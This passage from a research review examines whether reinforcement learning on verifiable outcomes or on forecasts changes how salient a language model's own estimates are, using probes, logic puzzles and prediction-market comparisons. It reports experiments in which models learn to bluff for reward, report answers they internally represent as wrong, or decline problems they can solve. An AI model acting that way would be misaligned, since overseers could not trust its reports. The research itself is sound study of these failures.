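Part of what the probe detected was writing style. Yeung and Ramaswamy showed this by training the model further with the probe's score as the reward, which raised the score to 0.99 while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%. In another run, which started from the model before outcome training, every response ended up using at least three stock features of tidy reasoning, such as "step by step", and only 8% of answers were correct. In the model trained on outcomes, these features correlated with correctness at 0.32, so the probe could use them to predict it. Some of the rise from 0.904 to 0.980 may therefore reflect a closer link between good style and correct answers.

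The trained model sometimes continued after its first answer. Given 76, 61, 49 and 62 and a target of 96, it wrote (62 + 61) − 76 + 49, which is right, and then (76 × 61) / 49, which is about 94.6. In 490 responses, the first answer was right and the last was wrong. Yeung and Ramaswamy used these responses to test whether the model still held the right answer internally. A probe at the start of each answer gave the right answers an average score of 0.856 and the wrong ones that replaced them 0.154. In responses where both answers were wrong, the last one scored 0.088.

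They conclude that the internal reading changes with the answer and that no hidden signal of the earlier success remains. That seems right about the first answer. But the probe predicts whether the *next* answer is correct, so a low score means that the activations indicate the new answer is probably wrong. If the model had revised its opinion and believed the new answer, the score should have been high. If the probe roughly tracks the model's own estimate, then in these responses the model gives an answer that it internally represents as probably wrong.

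The responses with several answers are also unusual. During training, generation stopped after the first answer, but the evaluation marked the end of a response differently, which let the model continue. In the larger model, fewer than one response in a thousand contained several answers.

Steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect on accuracy. Yeung and Ramaswamy pushed the activations at the end of the reasoning along this direction at three strengths, and accuracy differed from that with a random direction by −7, +2 and −3 percentage points. With 97 problems in each condition, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 7 points, so the test could have detected only a large effect. The probe's direction may carry information about correctness that the model doesn't use, or the test may have been too small.

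Even without these problems, Countdown could not distinguish the model's own estimate from a human view. The probe predicts whether the model's own equation is correct, and people have no common view on how to make 96 out of 76, 61, 49 and 62, so there is no $H$ to compare with any rise in $O$. Tic-tac-toe has the same limitation because it is too simple for widespread misconceptions about the best move.

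### Directions that turn during training

The Countdown probe kept working after training, but its direction may still have changed. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that someone else had trained with GRPO on school mathematics. A probe had to distinguish 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions in the test set. When refit after training, it had an AUROC of 1.00, the same as before. However, the cosine between the old and new directions averaged only 0.445 across layers, an angle of about 64 degrees, and was lowest in the middle of the network, at 0.17.

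Some of this apparent rotation was not caused by training, because many directions can separate two groups that are very easy to tell apart. Nabi found the direction in two ways, by fitting a probe and by subtracting the average activation of one group from that of the other. Even within the original model, the two resulting directions had an average cosine of only 0.85. But the 0.445 measured across training is much lower, and subtracting averages gave nearly the same figure, 0.453.

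After a turn of this size, an old probe could lose much of its margin and still put most pairs in the right order. If the activations are scattered equally in every direction around each group's average, the distance between the groups along the old probe's direction equals the distance along the best direction multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two. With a cosine of 0.445, an AUROC of 0.999 would drop to about 0.92.

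Nabi's experiment covers a single trained model and concerns topic rather than truth. A classifier that only counted words could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.99. However, nothing in GRPO's reward fixes the direction in which a model stores a distinction, so there is little reason to expect truth to be an exception.

### When a bluff pays better than a checked answer

Bottman and Oblomkov studied a reward that is exact for only one of two answers. Their motivating case is checking code, where a failed test proves that a program has a bug, but passed tests don't prove that it is correct. Rewarding the answer "correct" whenever the tests find nothing also rewards it for every buggy program that the tests miss.

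They reproduced this in their logic puzzles, which ask whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. An exact checker exists there for both answers, and they could choose to withhold it. The model can support "derivable" with a proof, and "underivable" with a complete list of everything that does follow. The payments were:

- 1 for "derivable" with a valid proof;
- $b$ for "derivable" without one, which Bottman and Oblomkov set to 0.6;
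- $r$ for "underivable" with a valid list, and nothing if the list is invalid.

No valid proof exists for an underivable puzzle, so answering "derivable" is a bluff, which always earns $b$. The honest answer earns $r$ only when the list is valid, which happens with probability $p$, so it earns $pr$ on average.

Now take a group of $n$ answers to one such puzzle, of which $k$ are bluffs. The group's average reward is expected to be $\big(kb+(n-k)pr\big)/n$. GRPO scores each answer by how far it lies above this average, so the expected scores are

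$$\text{bluff: }\frac{n-k}{n}(b-pr),\qquad \text{honest attempt: }\frac{k}{n}(pr-b).$$

Honest attempts gain if $pr>b$ and bluffs gain if $pr<b$, whatever the mixture of the two. Honesty should therefore survive when $pr/b>1$, which is the rule from the model of competing sources applied to two kinds of answer. When $pr<b$, bluffs earn more reward, so the language model can learn to bluff without reasoning about its grader.

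In the main experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters produced a valid list 77% of the time, so $r$ had to exceed $b/0.77$, which is about 0.78 when $b=0.6$. If $r$ were 0.90, a group with two bluffs and six honest attempts would give each bluff an expected score of −0.070 and each attempt +0.023. If $r$ were 0.70, the scores would be +0.046 and −0.015, and the model would gradually bluff more.

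Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles that the model labelled "underivable". It started at about 99%. The table shows where it ended, for the checker and for the lottery control, which paid honest answers at random at the starting success rate:

| $pr/b$ | $r$ | Honest at the end, checker | Honest at the end, lottery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0% | 0% |
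| 0.93 | 0.72 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 68–85% (four runs) | 0–1% (four runs) |
| 1.07 | 0.83 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 2.33 | 100% | 100% |

The runs at 0.95 lasted 160 steps and the others 100. Across seven conditions, which also included two code models and school mathematics, no run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov subtracted the group's average from each score but, unlike standard GRPO, did not divide the result by the group's standard deviation. They calculate that dividing would lower the threshold to about $r=b$ for this model, but did not test this.

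The checker makes a difference just below the threshold. When $pr/b$ was 0.95, bluffs got slightly more reward at first, and honest attempts became rarer. But the checker rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at writing them. By the end, its success rate had risen to about 0.86, which put $pr/b$ above 1, and honesty recovered. Under the lottery, better lists got no extra reward, the success rate stayed near 0.77, and every run below the threshold collapsed. The paper's title refers to this race between improving attempts and spreading bluffs.

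The order of training affects the result. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3.00 before lowering the ratio to 0.95, the model remained at least 89% honest.

### Did belief change, or only reporting?

A collapsed model answers "derivable" to nearly every puzzle. Bottman and Oblomkov tested whether its activations still distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles, using a frozen probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before any answer. In the ten collapsed runs from the main starting model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but at its original cutoff it classified 55–98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

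Both numbers fit the shift in scores described earlier. A score above the cutoff of 0 means "derivable". Underivable puzzles averaged between −18 and −9 in runs that stayed honest, and between +2 and +13 in collapsed runs. Derivable puzzles in collapsed runs averaged higher, between +22 and +27.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model still represents the truth but no longer reports it. The refit probes are good evidence that the information remains. They were at least 97.5% accurate on the collapsed models, and they can't have been predicting the model's upcoming answer, because the models almost always gave the same one. They would also have had trouble relying on superficial cues, because each underivable puzzle differs from a derivable one by a single condition in one rule.

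But information can remain in a model without being what the model treats as true. The starting model answered about 99% of underivable puzzles correctly, so when the researchers fitted the frozen probe, the truth and the model's upcoming answer almost always matched. The probe's direction may mix the two. If so, a model that had learned only to say "derivable" would produce this shift in scores with no change in its own estimate of whether a puzzle is derivable. Alternatively, the estimate itself may have changed, and the model now treats most underivable puzzles as probably derivable, though with less confidence than derivable ones. AUROC can't distinguish these possibilities because it depends only on how the scores are ranked.

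The way bluffing spread suggests that training changed the model's reporting. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov measured how far an update on one puzzle would move the answer on another. An update on a derivable puzzle moved the answers to underivable puzzles about as much as an update on another underivable puzzle did (a ratio of 1.03). Training could therefore shift all the answers together, as if it were adjusting a single preference for a word.

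This shared push also caused errors in the opposite direction. With a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to report bugs so readily that they called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74%. After 30 steps of training on buggy programs alone, one of them called every correct program buggy. A general habit of answering "buggy" would more plausibly explain this than a separate change of belief about each program.

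A better test would ask the collapsed model for something else that depends on the same fact. For example, the model could be asked to list everything that follows from a puzzle's rules, with no mention of the goal and no reward. Correct lists would show that it could still work out the truth and use it, and that the collapse was specific to the question it was trained on. More general deception probes can become unreliable after this kind of training, so they are a poor substitute.

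The same experiments include a cleaner test of whether a checker makes truth easier to read. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on harder puzzles and rewarded it only for valid proofs and lists, so bluffs went unrewarded. After 200 steps, its success rate on underivable puzzles had risen from 0.66 to 0.77, but the truth was no easier to read from its activations. A refit probe was 90.8% accurate, compared with 90.4% before training, and the frozen probe was 88.8% accurate. With 240 test puzzles, these differences are well within chance.

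This seems to conflict with the Countdown result, but the two studies probed activations at different points. Bottman and Oblomkov probed the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Nagar and Tan, who also found no change, probed the same point. Yeung and Ramaswamy probed the end of the reasoning, when the model had already tried several combinations in writing. One explanation is that training with a checker improves what a model works out in writing more than what it represents when it first reads the question. This is a guess, since the tasks differ in other ways too, but testers could check it by probing both points in the same model.

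### Paying for "I don't know"

A checker can also reward a model for declining to answer, which tests whether the model can act on its own sense of whether it is right. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on factual questions with two versions of the reward. In the two-level version, a correct answer earned 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earned −1. In the three-level version, "I don't know" earned 0.

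The choice of reward determines when the model should guess. If its answer has probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward for answering is $q-(1-q)=2q-1$. Under the two-level reward, answering is always at least as good as declining, which gives −1, so the model should guess however unsure it is. Under the three-level reward, declining gives 0, so the model should answer only if $q$ is above one half.

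Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents to consult, gave these results on the CRAG benchmark of factual questions:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| two-level reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| three-level reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The two-level reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. Its drawback was clearer when the model had no documents. Training then reduced the share of questions the model declined from 15.4% to zero, but correct answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points, while wrong answers rose by 12.7.

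On a set of very hard questions, where almost no method found the answer, the model trained with the three-level reward declined 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the two-level reward was wrong on nearly all of them. Declining was also more frequent when it earned a higher reward. When Wei and colleagues changed the reward for "I don't know" to −0.5, which makes answering worthwhile at only 25% confidence, the model declined 15.4% of the questions. With a reward of +0.5, which raises that threshold to 75%, it declined 33.7%.

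To decline the right questions, a model has to use some internal indication of whether its answer is good. Only the three-level reward gives it an incentive to do so. Two forms of outcome-based training that use the same correct answers can therefore have opposite effects on how much a model's own confidence affects its output. Measuring accuracy alone would have hidden this difference, because the model trained with the two-level reward, which suppressed its doubts, was also the most accurate. Wei and colleagues used other language models as judges in their evaluations and measured only outputs, so their study doesn't show what happened to the model's activations.

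A model can also say "I don't know" about problems it can solve. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model on school mathematics, where it started with an accuracy of about 70%. When they set the penalty for a wrong answer so high that answering required 90% confidence, the model declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Someone who took these responses literally would conclude that it could no longer do the mathematics. Finding out what it could still do would require a probe for correctness or a change in the penalty.

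### Random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) found that even random rewards can improve some models, as Bottman and Oblomkov note in their review of related work. The paper attributes the effect to clipping, which limits how far a single update can change a token's probability. Clipping can favour whatever the model already tends to write, so if those tendencies are good, the model may improve even when the reward contains no information.

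Later studies make the effect look less general. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that whether random rewards help depends on which version of a model receives them, even on synthetic problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) used arithmetic problems that could not have appeared in the model's training text and found that the gains were small and unstable. Some of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from the model recalling benchmark questions.

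The lottery in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment, a partly random reward, did not improve the model's lists, so the gains under the checker can be credited to the checker. The Countdown probe has no such comparison. A tester should also try more than one family of models, since the Countdown and logic puzzle experiments and Nabi's comparison all used versions of Qwen.

### Does RLVR only sharpen what was already there?

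Random rewards are part of a wider debate about whether RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at giving good answers it could already give some of the time, or can also teach it to solve problems that were previously beyond it.

The case for sharpening starts from the fact that GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every answer in the group is wrong, because all the answers receive the same reward and none is above average. With a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains a correct answer only about 8% of the time, and with a success rate of zero it never does. Correct answers that the model fails to sample can even become less likely, as probability moves to the ones it did sample.

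The results on small models mostly fit this view. Nagar and Tan found that GRPO added no information that their probes could detect. Wei and colleagues' model was already more accurate before training, and declined to answer more often, when they sampled many answers and took the most common one. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing features, whereas training on worked examples adds new ones.

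*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proposes that skill grows first on problems a model can partly solve and then spreads to slightly harder ones. If this repeats enough times, a model could solve problems it originally had no measurable chance of solving. Experiments that last 100 or 200 training steps, on models with at most a few billion parameters, provide little evidence of how far this could go.

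The hypothesis that training on outcomes makes a model's own estimate more salient is a claim about sharpening. Testers can separate sharpening from new learning by sampling many answers to each disagreement question before training. If the model sometimes gives the true answer before training and gives it more often afterwards, training has probably made something the model already had more prominent. If the true answer appears after training but never appeared in hundreds of earlier samples, the model has more likely learned something new.

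## Language models trained on resolved forecasts and tool results

Unlike tic-tac-toe and Countdown, questions about future events have both an outcome and a human view. Nobody knows the answer when the model makes its forecast, so the model can't be repeating an answer from a textbook, and the event later settles the question. People bet on many of these questions in prediction markets such as Polymarket, where a contract pays $1 if the event happens. The contract's price on a given date measures the human view as a number, so a price of 60 cents means the crowd puts the chance at about 60%.

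The market's opinion is also a demanding standard, because traders with money at stake are probably better informed than most people who write about the news. A model could move far from the typical columnist's opinion before it reached the market's. As with Maia's nine chess networks, the tester has to specify which humans the model is being compared with.

### Scoring a forecast

The *Brier score* of a forecast is $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the event's true chance is $q$, the expected score is

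$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2.$$

The term $q(1-q)$ reflects how unpredictable the event is, and no forecaster can remove it. The rest of the expected Brier score is smallest when $p=q$, so an honest forecast does best on average. Most of the studies below use the negative Brier score as the reward.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7, the crowd's forecast is 0.5 and the model's is 0.65. The crowd's expected Brier score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, and the model's is 0.21 + 0.0025 = 0.2125, where lower is better. But the crowd scores better on any one question if the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. The difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.137, so the average gap of 0.0375 reaches two standard errors only after about 54 such questions. If the crowd's forecast were 0.6, it would take about 150. These figures assume independent questions,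 unlike ten questions about the same election.

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The expected calibration error sorts forecasts into bins and averages the gap between the stated probability and the share of events that happened. Calibration alone doesn't require much knowledge. In a tournament where 19% of the questions resolve "yes", someone who answers 19% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and can't tell any of them apart. A standard decomposition makes this explicit:

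$$\text{Brier score}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, and uncertainty depends only on the questions. Training can therefore improve the score just by changing a model's 90% forecasts to 70%.

To test whether a model knows something that the crowd doesn't, it helps to split the comparison differently. If $m$ is the crowd's forecast, then

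$$(p-m)^2-2(p-m)(y-m)$$

is the model's Brier score minus the crowd's. The squared distance $(p-m)^2$ is the price of departing from the crowd, and the model always pays it. The product $(p-m)(y-m)$ is positive when the outcome falls on the model's side of the crowd's forecast. If this product is positive on average, the model has some information that the crowd lacks, because moving the crowd's forecast slightly towards the model's would improve it. The model can still have the worse score overall if it departs too far.

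### Trained forecasters and the crowd

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 others that a program had generated. The prompt contained the question and earlier news headlines. The market price was not in the prompt, and the researchers used it only as a benchmark for 1,265 later questions:

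| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| the model after training, combining seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The crowd was still clearly better. But the researchers also simulated buying one contract on each question, on whichever side of the price the model's forecast fell, with trading costs of one cent per contract. The trained model made a profit of $52. A profit requires outcomes to fall on the model's side of the price, so this comes close to measuring the product above. Judging by the market's Brier score, luck alone would move the total by about $14 if the questions were independent, so the trained model probably had information that the price didn't reflect.

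The simulation is weaker evidence that training supplied this information. OpenAI's o1, which had none of this training, made $39, and luck could easily account for the other $13. The simulation also used the last quoted price, which in a quiet market may be older than the headlines in the prompt.

Better calibration accounts for roughly 0.004 of the 0.025 fall in the Brier score. This estimate uses the squared calibration error as the score's reliability term, and the two are equal if the gap between forecast and observed frequency is the same size in every bin. By this estimate, most of the improvement came from the model getting better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

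The same calculation gives a different answer for *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions that a program generated from news. The events had already happened, but the model saw only text from before a cutoff date. On 293 questions that people wrote for the forecasting site Metaculus, the Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and the calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Better calibration would account for about half of the improvement in Brier score. The model started out barely better than a forecaster who always says 50%, so basic good forecasting habits could improve its score a lot. The study doesn't compare the model with the Metaculus crowd, so it can't show whether the model learned to agree or disagree with people.

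*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 52,000 questions with free-form answers. Other language models wrote the questions from news articles published up to April 2025. A sample question in the paper, about a later event, is who will become prime minister of Ukraine in July 2025. After training, OpenForecaster was competitive with much larger commercial models in accuracy and calibration. No crowd forecasts or market prices existed for these questions, so the prompt could not include them, and nobody can say how far the model's answers departed from popular expectation.

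The study does show how the choice of score affects what a model learns. The model gave an answer and a confidence $c$, and a version of the Brier score gave it $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one. A model that honestly reports its chance of being right receives $c^2$ on average. On a hard question where $c=0.05$, this is only 0.0025, so the model has little to gain from looking for a better answer. Chandak and colleagues found that this reward alone discouraged exploration on hard questions, while rewarding only accuracy damaged calibration, so they added the two rewards together.

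A companion post, *OpenForecaster*, reports on contradictions among the trained model's forecasts. Most kinds became less severe, with those involving "and" falling by 42% or 75%, depending on the measure. But contradictions between a claim and its negation rose by 37% or 46%. These results concern stated forecasts rather than activations, but contrast-consistent search looks for consistency under negation, so a tester shouldn't assume that outcome-based training improves it.

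Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added searching to the training in *ALPHABET*. Their model, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air, searched a dated news archive and forecast 1,028 Polymarket events at several dates before each one resolved. The prompt gave the question, the possible outcomes, the rule for settling it and the date, but no market price. On 230 later events, the model's top choice was right 50.5% of the time, up from 41.6%. Calibration can't explain this gain, because making a model more or less confident doesn't change which outcome it ranks first.

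The crowd still forecast better than the trained model. On a geometric average, it gave the actual outcome about 2.1 times as much probability as the model did before training, and about 1.5 times as much after. This average can't show which was right when the two disagreed. A model that had only learned to forecast as traders do would produce the same pattern.

Ye and colleagues also applied OpenForecaster's recipe to GLM-4.5-Air, and the gap between the model and the crowd grew on these events. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the recipe trains a model to give one answer with a confidence, so the researchers had to spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outcomes.

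Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (*Do Your Own Research*, 2026) trained another search agent on 2,113 Polymarket questions with the price hidden. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and before training it had failed to submit a forecast for about a fifth of the questions. But its forecasts departed from the crowd's and were on balance less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.254 on 265 test questions against the crowd's 0.189. Saying 50% every time would have scored slightly better than the model. On the 104 questions where the price was between 30% and 70%, the model scored 0.274 and the crowd scored 0.232. Afifi and colleagues emphasise that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the margin was 0.002.

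When Afifi and colleagues let the models see the price, every model's score moved close to the crowd's, so a test that leaves the price in the prompt mostly measures copying. If training had made the model's own estimate more salient than the crowd's, hiding the price should have worsened the trained model's score less than the untrained model's, but both scores worsened by about 0.04. This is weak evidence about salience, because the trained model never saw a price during training and so had no chance to learn how much weight to give one.

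Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (March 2026) describes training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score on Metaculus questions rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The gain was only 3 points when the model had neither background research nor the forecasting tools built by Mantic, a forecasting company. The trained model's forecasts differed from those of most leading models, and it received 40% of the weight in the best combination of five forecasts. Because the other models also learned from human text, this useful disagreement might reflect some independence from the human view, though Grok 4 was similarly distinctive without this training. Mantic's system also beat the Metaculus community in an autumn 2025 tournament using models that had not been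 trained this way.

### What a forecaster's activations contain

A model that states a 90% forecast may have a more cautious internal estimate. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) looked for such an estimate in Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers had trained on forecasting outcomes. They fitted a probe to predict whether the model's answer would prove right, then tested it on 3,020 answers to 302 questions.

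The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. When the model said 93%, it was right 70% of the time. But both ranked right answers above wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for the stated confidence. The probe was also trained on thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence had not been corrected this way. Using the same answers to recalibrate the stated confidence, so that 93% becomes 70%, would probably have improved it just as much. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the model has a better estimate than it reports. On these questions, the result is equally consistent with the model having only one estimate and reporting it on a miscalibrated scale.

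The evidence for an estimate separate from the stated confidence is stronger in two GLM models that Sarfati and colleagues used without forecasting training. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783, compared with 0.691 for the stated confidence. The probe's advantage remained after they excluded answers whose reasoning had already revealed a probability. Forecasting training may close this gap by making the stated confidence match the estimate already in the model's activations, which would mean that the model's own estimate has more influence on its output. But the trained and untrained models come from different families, so comparing them can't establish this.

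The study doesn't report the obvious check, which is to fit the same forecasting probe to Qwen3-8B before its forecasting training. It compares that model before and after training only on mathematics, with a different training recipe. There, the AUROC of a refit probe rose from 0.894 to 0.929. The two probes read different layers, and the two models had different prompts and wrote their own solutions, so this rise has the same weaknesses as evidence as the one in Countdown.

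#### Before and after the reasoning

Most of the forecast seems to be in place before the model writes anything. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger, 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately by giving it an empty reasoning section. On 67% of the questions, it gave the answer it most often reached after reasoning. Its confidence with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In the smaller model, a probe at the end of the prompt already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

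On Countdown, by contrast, training improved the probe only at the end of the reasoning. The model has to work out a sum, whereas it may forecast mostly by recognising which outcome the articles in its prompt favour. The 8B model was right 86–94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26–33% of the time when they didn't. Probing forecasts at the end of the prompt is useful to testers because the text up to that point is the same before and after training. The accuracy gap also suggests that much of what looks like the model's own estimate may come from journalists.

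The activations reveal influences that the written reasoning omits. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time from the prompt, in 1,303 cases. The stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of them, but in 107 of those the reasoning changed no more than it usually does by chance. In those 107 cases, the probe's reading moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

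Across all the removals, changes in the reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215 with changes in the forecast. The probe's correlation was 0.565, but that figure also includes 489 cases in which the researchers added a fabricated article, so the two correlations aren't directly comparable. The probe and the stated probability also both estimate whether the answer is right, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

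The results with fabricated articles bear more directly on the human view. On 81.2% of the questions, the model changed its forecast to fit the false article and cited it openly. On another 14.7%, it mentioned the article but did not follow it. Training on outcomes had not made this model sceptical of what people write. The articles in its training were ordinary news, so training did little to encourage scepticism. In the model of competing sources, a source that is usually right gains weight, whoever wrote it.

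### Tool results as evidence and as reward

A tool result can give a model feedback from the world either by entering the prompt, where the model reads it before answering, or by determining the reward after the model has answered.

| Tool | Result as evidence | Result as reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| running code | Ye and colleagues' agent calculates how often similar events have happened | a set of tests decides whether the model's program passes |
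| searching the news | the agent reads articles from before the forecast date | in *Future-as-Label*, another model reads later articles and decides whether the event happened |

Evidence changes a model's answer to one question without changing its parameters, whereas the reward changes the parameters and therefore later answers. Developers don't train the model to predict the evidence itself. In *FutureWorld* (2026), an environment that trains agents on live questions, each update adjusts the probability of the agent's search queries but not of the text that the search returned. Otherwise, the model would also learn to imitate the articles it found, which would be a form of training on human text. Ye and colleagues treat the output of Python programs the same way.

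The reward still affects which evidence the model looks for. To separate better searching from better judgement, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave both sets to several models that couldn't search. Each forecast slightly better with the articles found after training, by 0.011 to 0.016 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, and it was better by 0.035 with no articles. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the model turned what it knew and read into probabilities.

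A tester should copy this design and use the same saved tool results before and after training. Otherwise, a probe might improve only because the trained model found a page that states the answer. The type of tool also matters, because a program's output doesn't express anyone's opinion, while a news search mostly returns human writing, including expert predictions and sometimes betting odds. A search agent could learn to rely more on the human view even though its reward depends only on outcomes.

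### Leaks and badly chosen questions

Leaked answers are the most serious problem for this kind of test, because they produce the same result the first hypothesis predicts. A model that has seen the outcome will disagree with the earlier market price and be right. The outcome may be in the model's pretraining text, in an article with the wrong date, or in the wording of the question.

The outcome can even leak through the choice of questions. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and one asks whether a minister will resign before December. That question can have resolved by June only if something settled it early, most likely a resignation. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their Polymarket model only on questions that were originally due to close before they built the dataset. They also showed the model each training question only once, because a second pass made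 it memorize the outcomes.

Chandak and colleagues found that a model's forecasts got worse when they left hints about the answer in its training questions, possibly because the model learned to look for hints. *Curating the Future* (2026), a later version of that work, also reports that training directly on the uncurated questions lowers performance.

People also decide which questions to ask, and they often ask about dramatic events that don't happen. In one Metaculus tournament, only 18.8% of the yes-or-no questions of the kind Mantic used resolved "yes". Forecasting 18.8% for every question in the next tournament would have scored 22.3, more than half of what gpt-oss-120b scored before training. A model could get a good part of its reward by learning that people tend to ask about events that don't happen. The questions also cover topics unevenly. In Afifi and colleagues' training set,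 40% were about politics and 34% about cryptocurrency or finance, so a change in salience on those topics may not carry over to medicine or history.

Resolutions depend on people too. The Ukrainian question resolved according to an official announcement, and *Future-as-Label* relied on news reports. For most events this makes no practical difference. But if a question were about whether a government had carried out a secret attack, training would reward the forecast that matched the later reports, even if those reports were false.

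### Overconfidence and luck

Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that Bottman and Oblomkov left out. According to Ye and colleagues, Bereket and Leskovec showed in 2025 that this division can make a model overconfident about uncertain yes-or-no outcomes.

A simple case shows why. Suppose all the forecasts in a group are close to $p$. If the event happens, raising a forecast improves its reward at the rate $2(1-p)$. If it doesn't happen, raising the forecast lowers the reward at the rate $2p$. The average push is

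$$2q(1-p)-2(1-q)p=2(q-p),$$

which is zero when the forecast equals the true chance. But the spread of rewards within the group is proportional to the same two rates, so dividing by it cancels them. An event that happens then pushes the forecasts up exactly as hard as an event that doesn't happen pushes them down. The average push becomes proportional to $q-(1-q)=2q-1$, which no longer depends on the forecast. For an event with a 70% chance, it stays positive however high the forecast already is, and training drives the forecast towards 100%.

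In the Polymarket study, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. One model trained with the division gave a probability of exactly zero to Donald Trump saying "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Ye and colleagues found that the division made the model's probabilities worse, but its top choice was correct about as often. A tester who looked only at stated forecasts could mistake the more extreme probabilities for stronger conviction about the world.

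Confidence can also grow during research. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) followed a GRPO-trained agent through 229 questions. Its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% as it gathered evidence, while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

Luck is harder to remove than overconfidence, because each event happens only once. Afifi and colleagues give an example from their trained agent. The question, dated June 2026, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The agent searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and reasoned as if that election were still to come. It gave a probability of 20%, the question resolved "no", and the forecast received a very good score of 0.04. In training, this muddled reasoning would have earned 0.96 out of a possible 1. Averaging out the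 luck requires more questions, not more sampled answers to the same question, since those are all graded against one outcome.

Market prices offer a less noisy reward than outcomes. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between the two as a trade-off between variance and bias. Prices move every day, so they provide many more targets, but they also contain the traders' errors. That bias is a drawback for developers, but it makes prices useful as a control in an experiment. One copy of a model could train on the reward $-(p-y)^2$ and another on $-(p-m)^2$, where $p$ is the model's forecast, $y$ the outcome and $m$ the market price. Both copies would see the same questions and articles, with the price hidden. The first would do best by reporting the true probability, and the second by predicting the price. Probes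 for the likely outcome and for the market price could then show whether training on outcomes rather than people's opinions makes a model's own estimate more salient. The questions would have to include many on which the crowd was badly wrong, because the two rewards favor nearly the same forecasts on the rest.

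## Language models trained on human approval

A reward based on market prices stays fairly close to the truth because traders in a prediction market lose money when they are wrong. Raters who compare chatbot replies face no penalty for preferring a reply that is pleasant but mistaken. The second hypothesis, that training on their approval makes a model's own estimate less salient, concerns both models' outputs and their activations, and researchers have much better evidence about the outputs.

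### How raters' mistakes enter the reward

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which raters watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but raters thought it was holding the ball and approved.

Lang and Forré describe the general problem with two sums. Suppose that a behaviour has several features, each present with strength $\lambda_i$, and that the rater values feature $i$ at $R_i$. The rater can only score the strengths they believe are present, $\epsilon_i$. The behaviour's worth by the rater's own values, $G$, and the score it receives, $G_O$, are therefore

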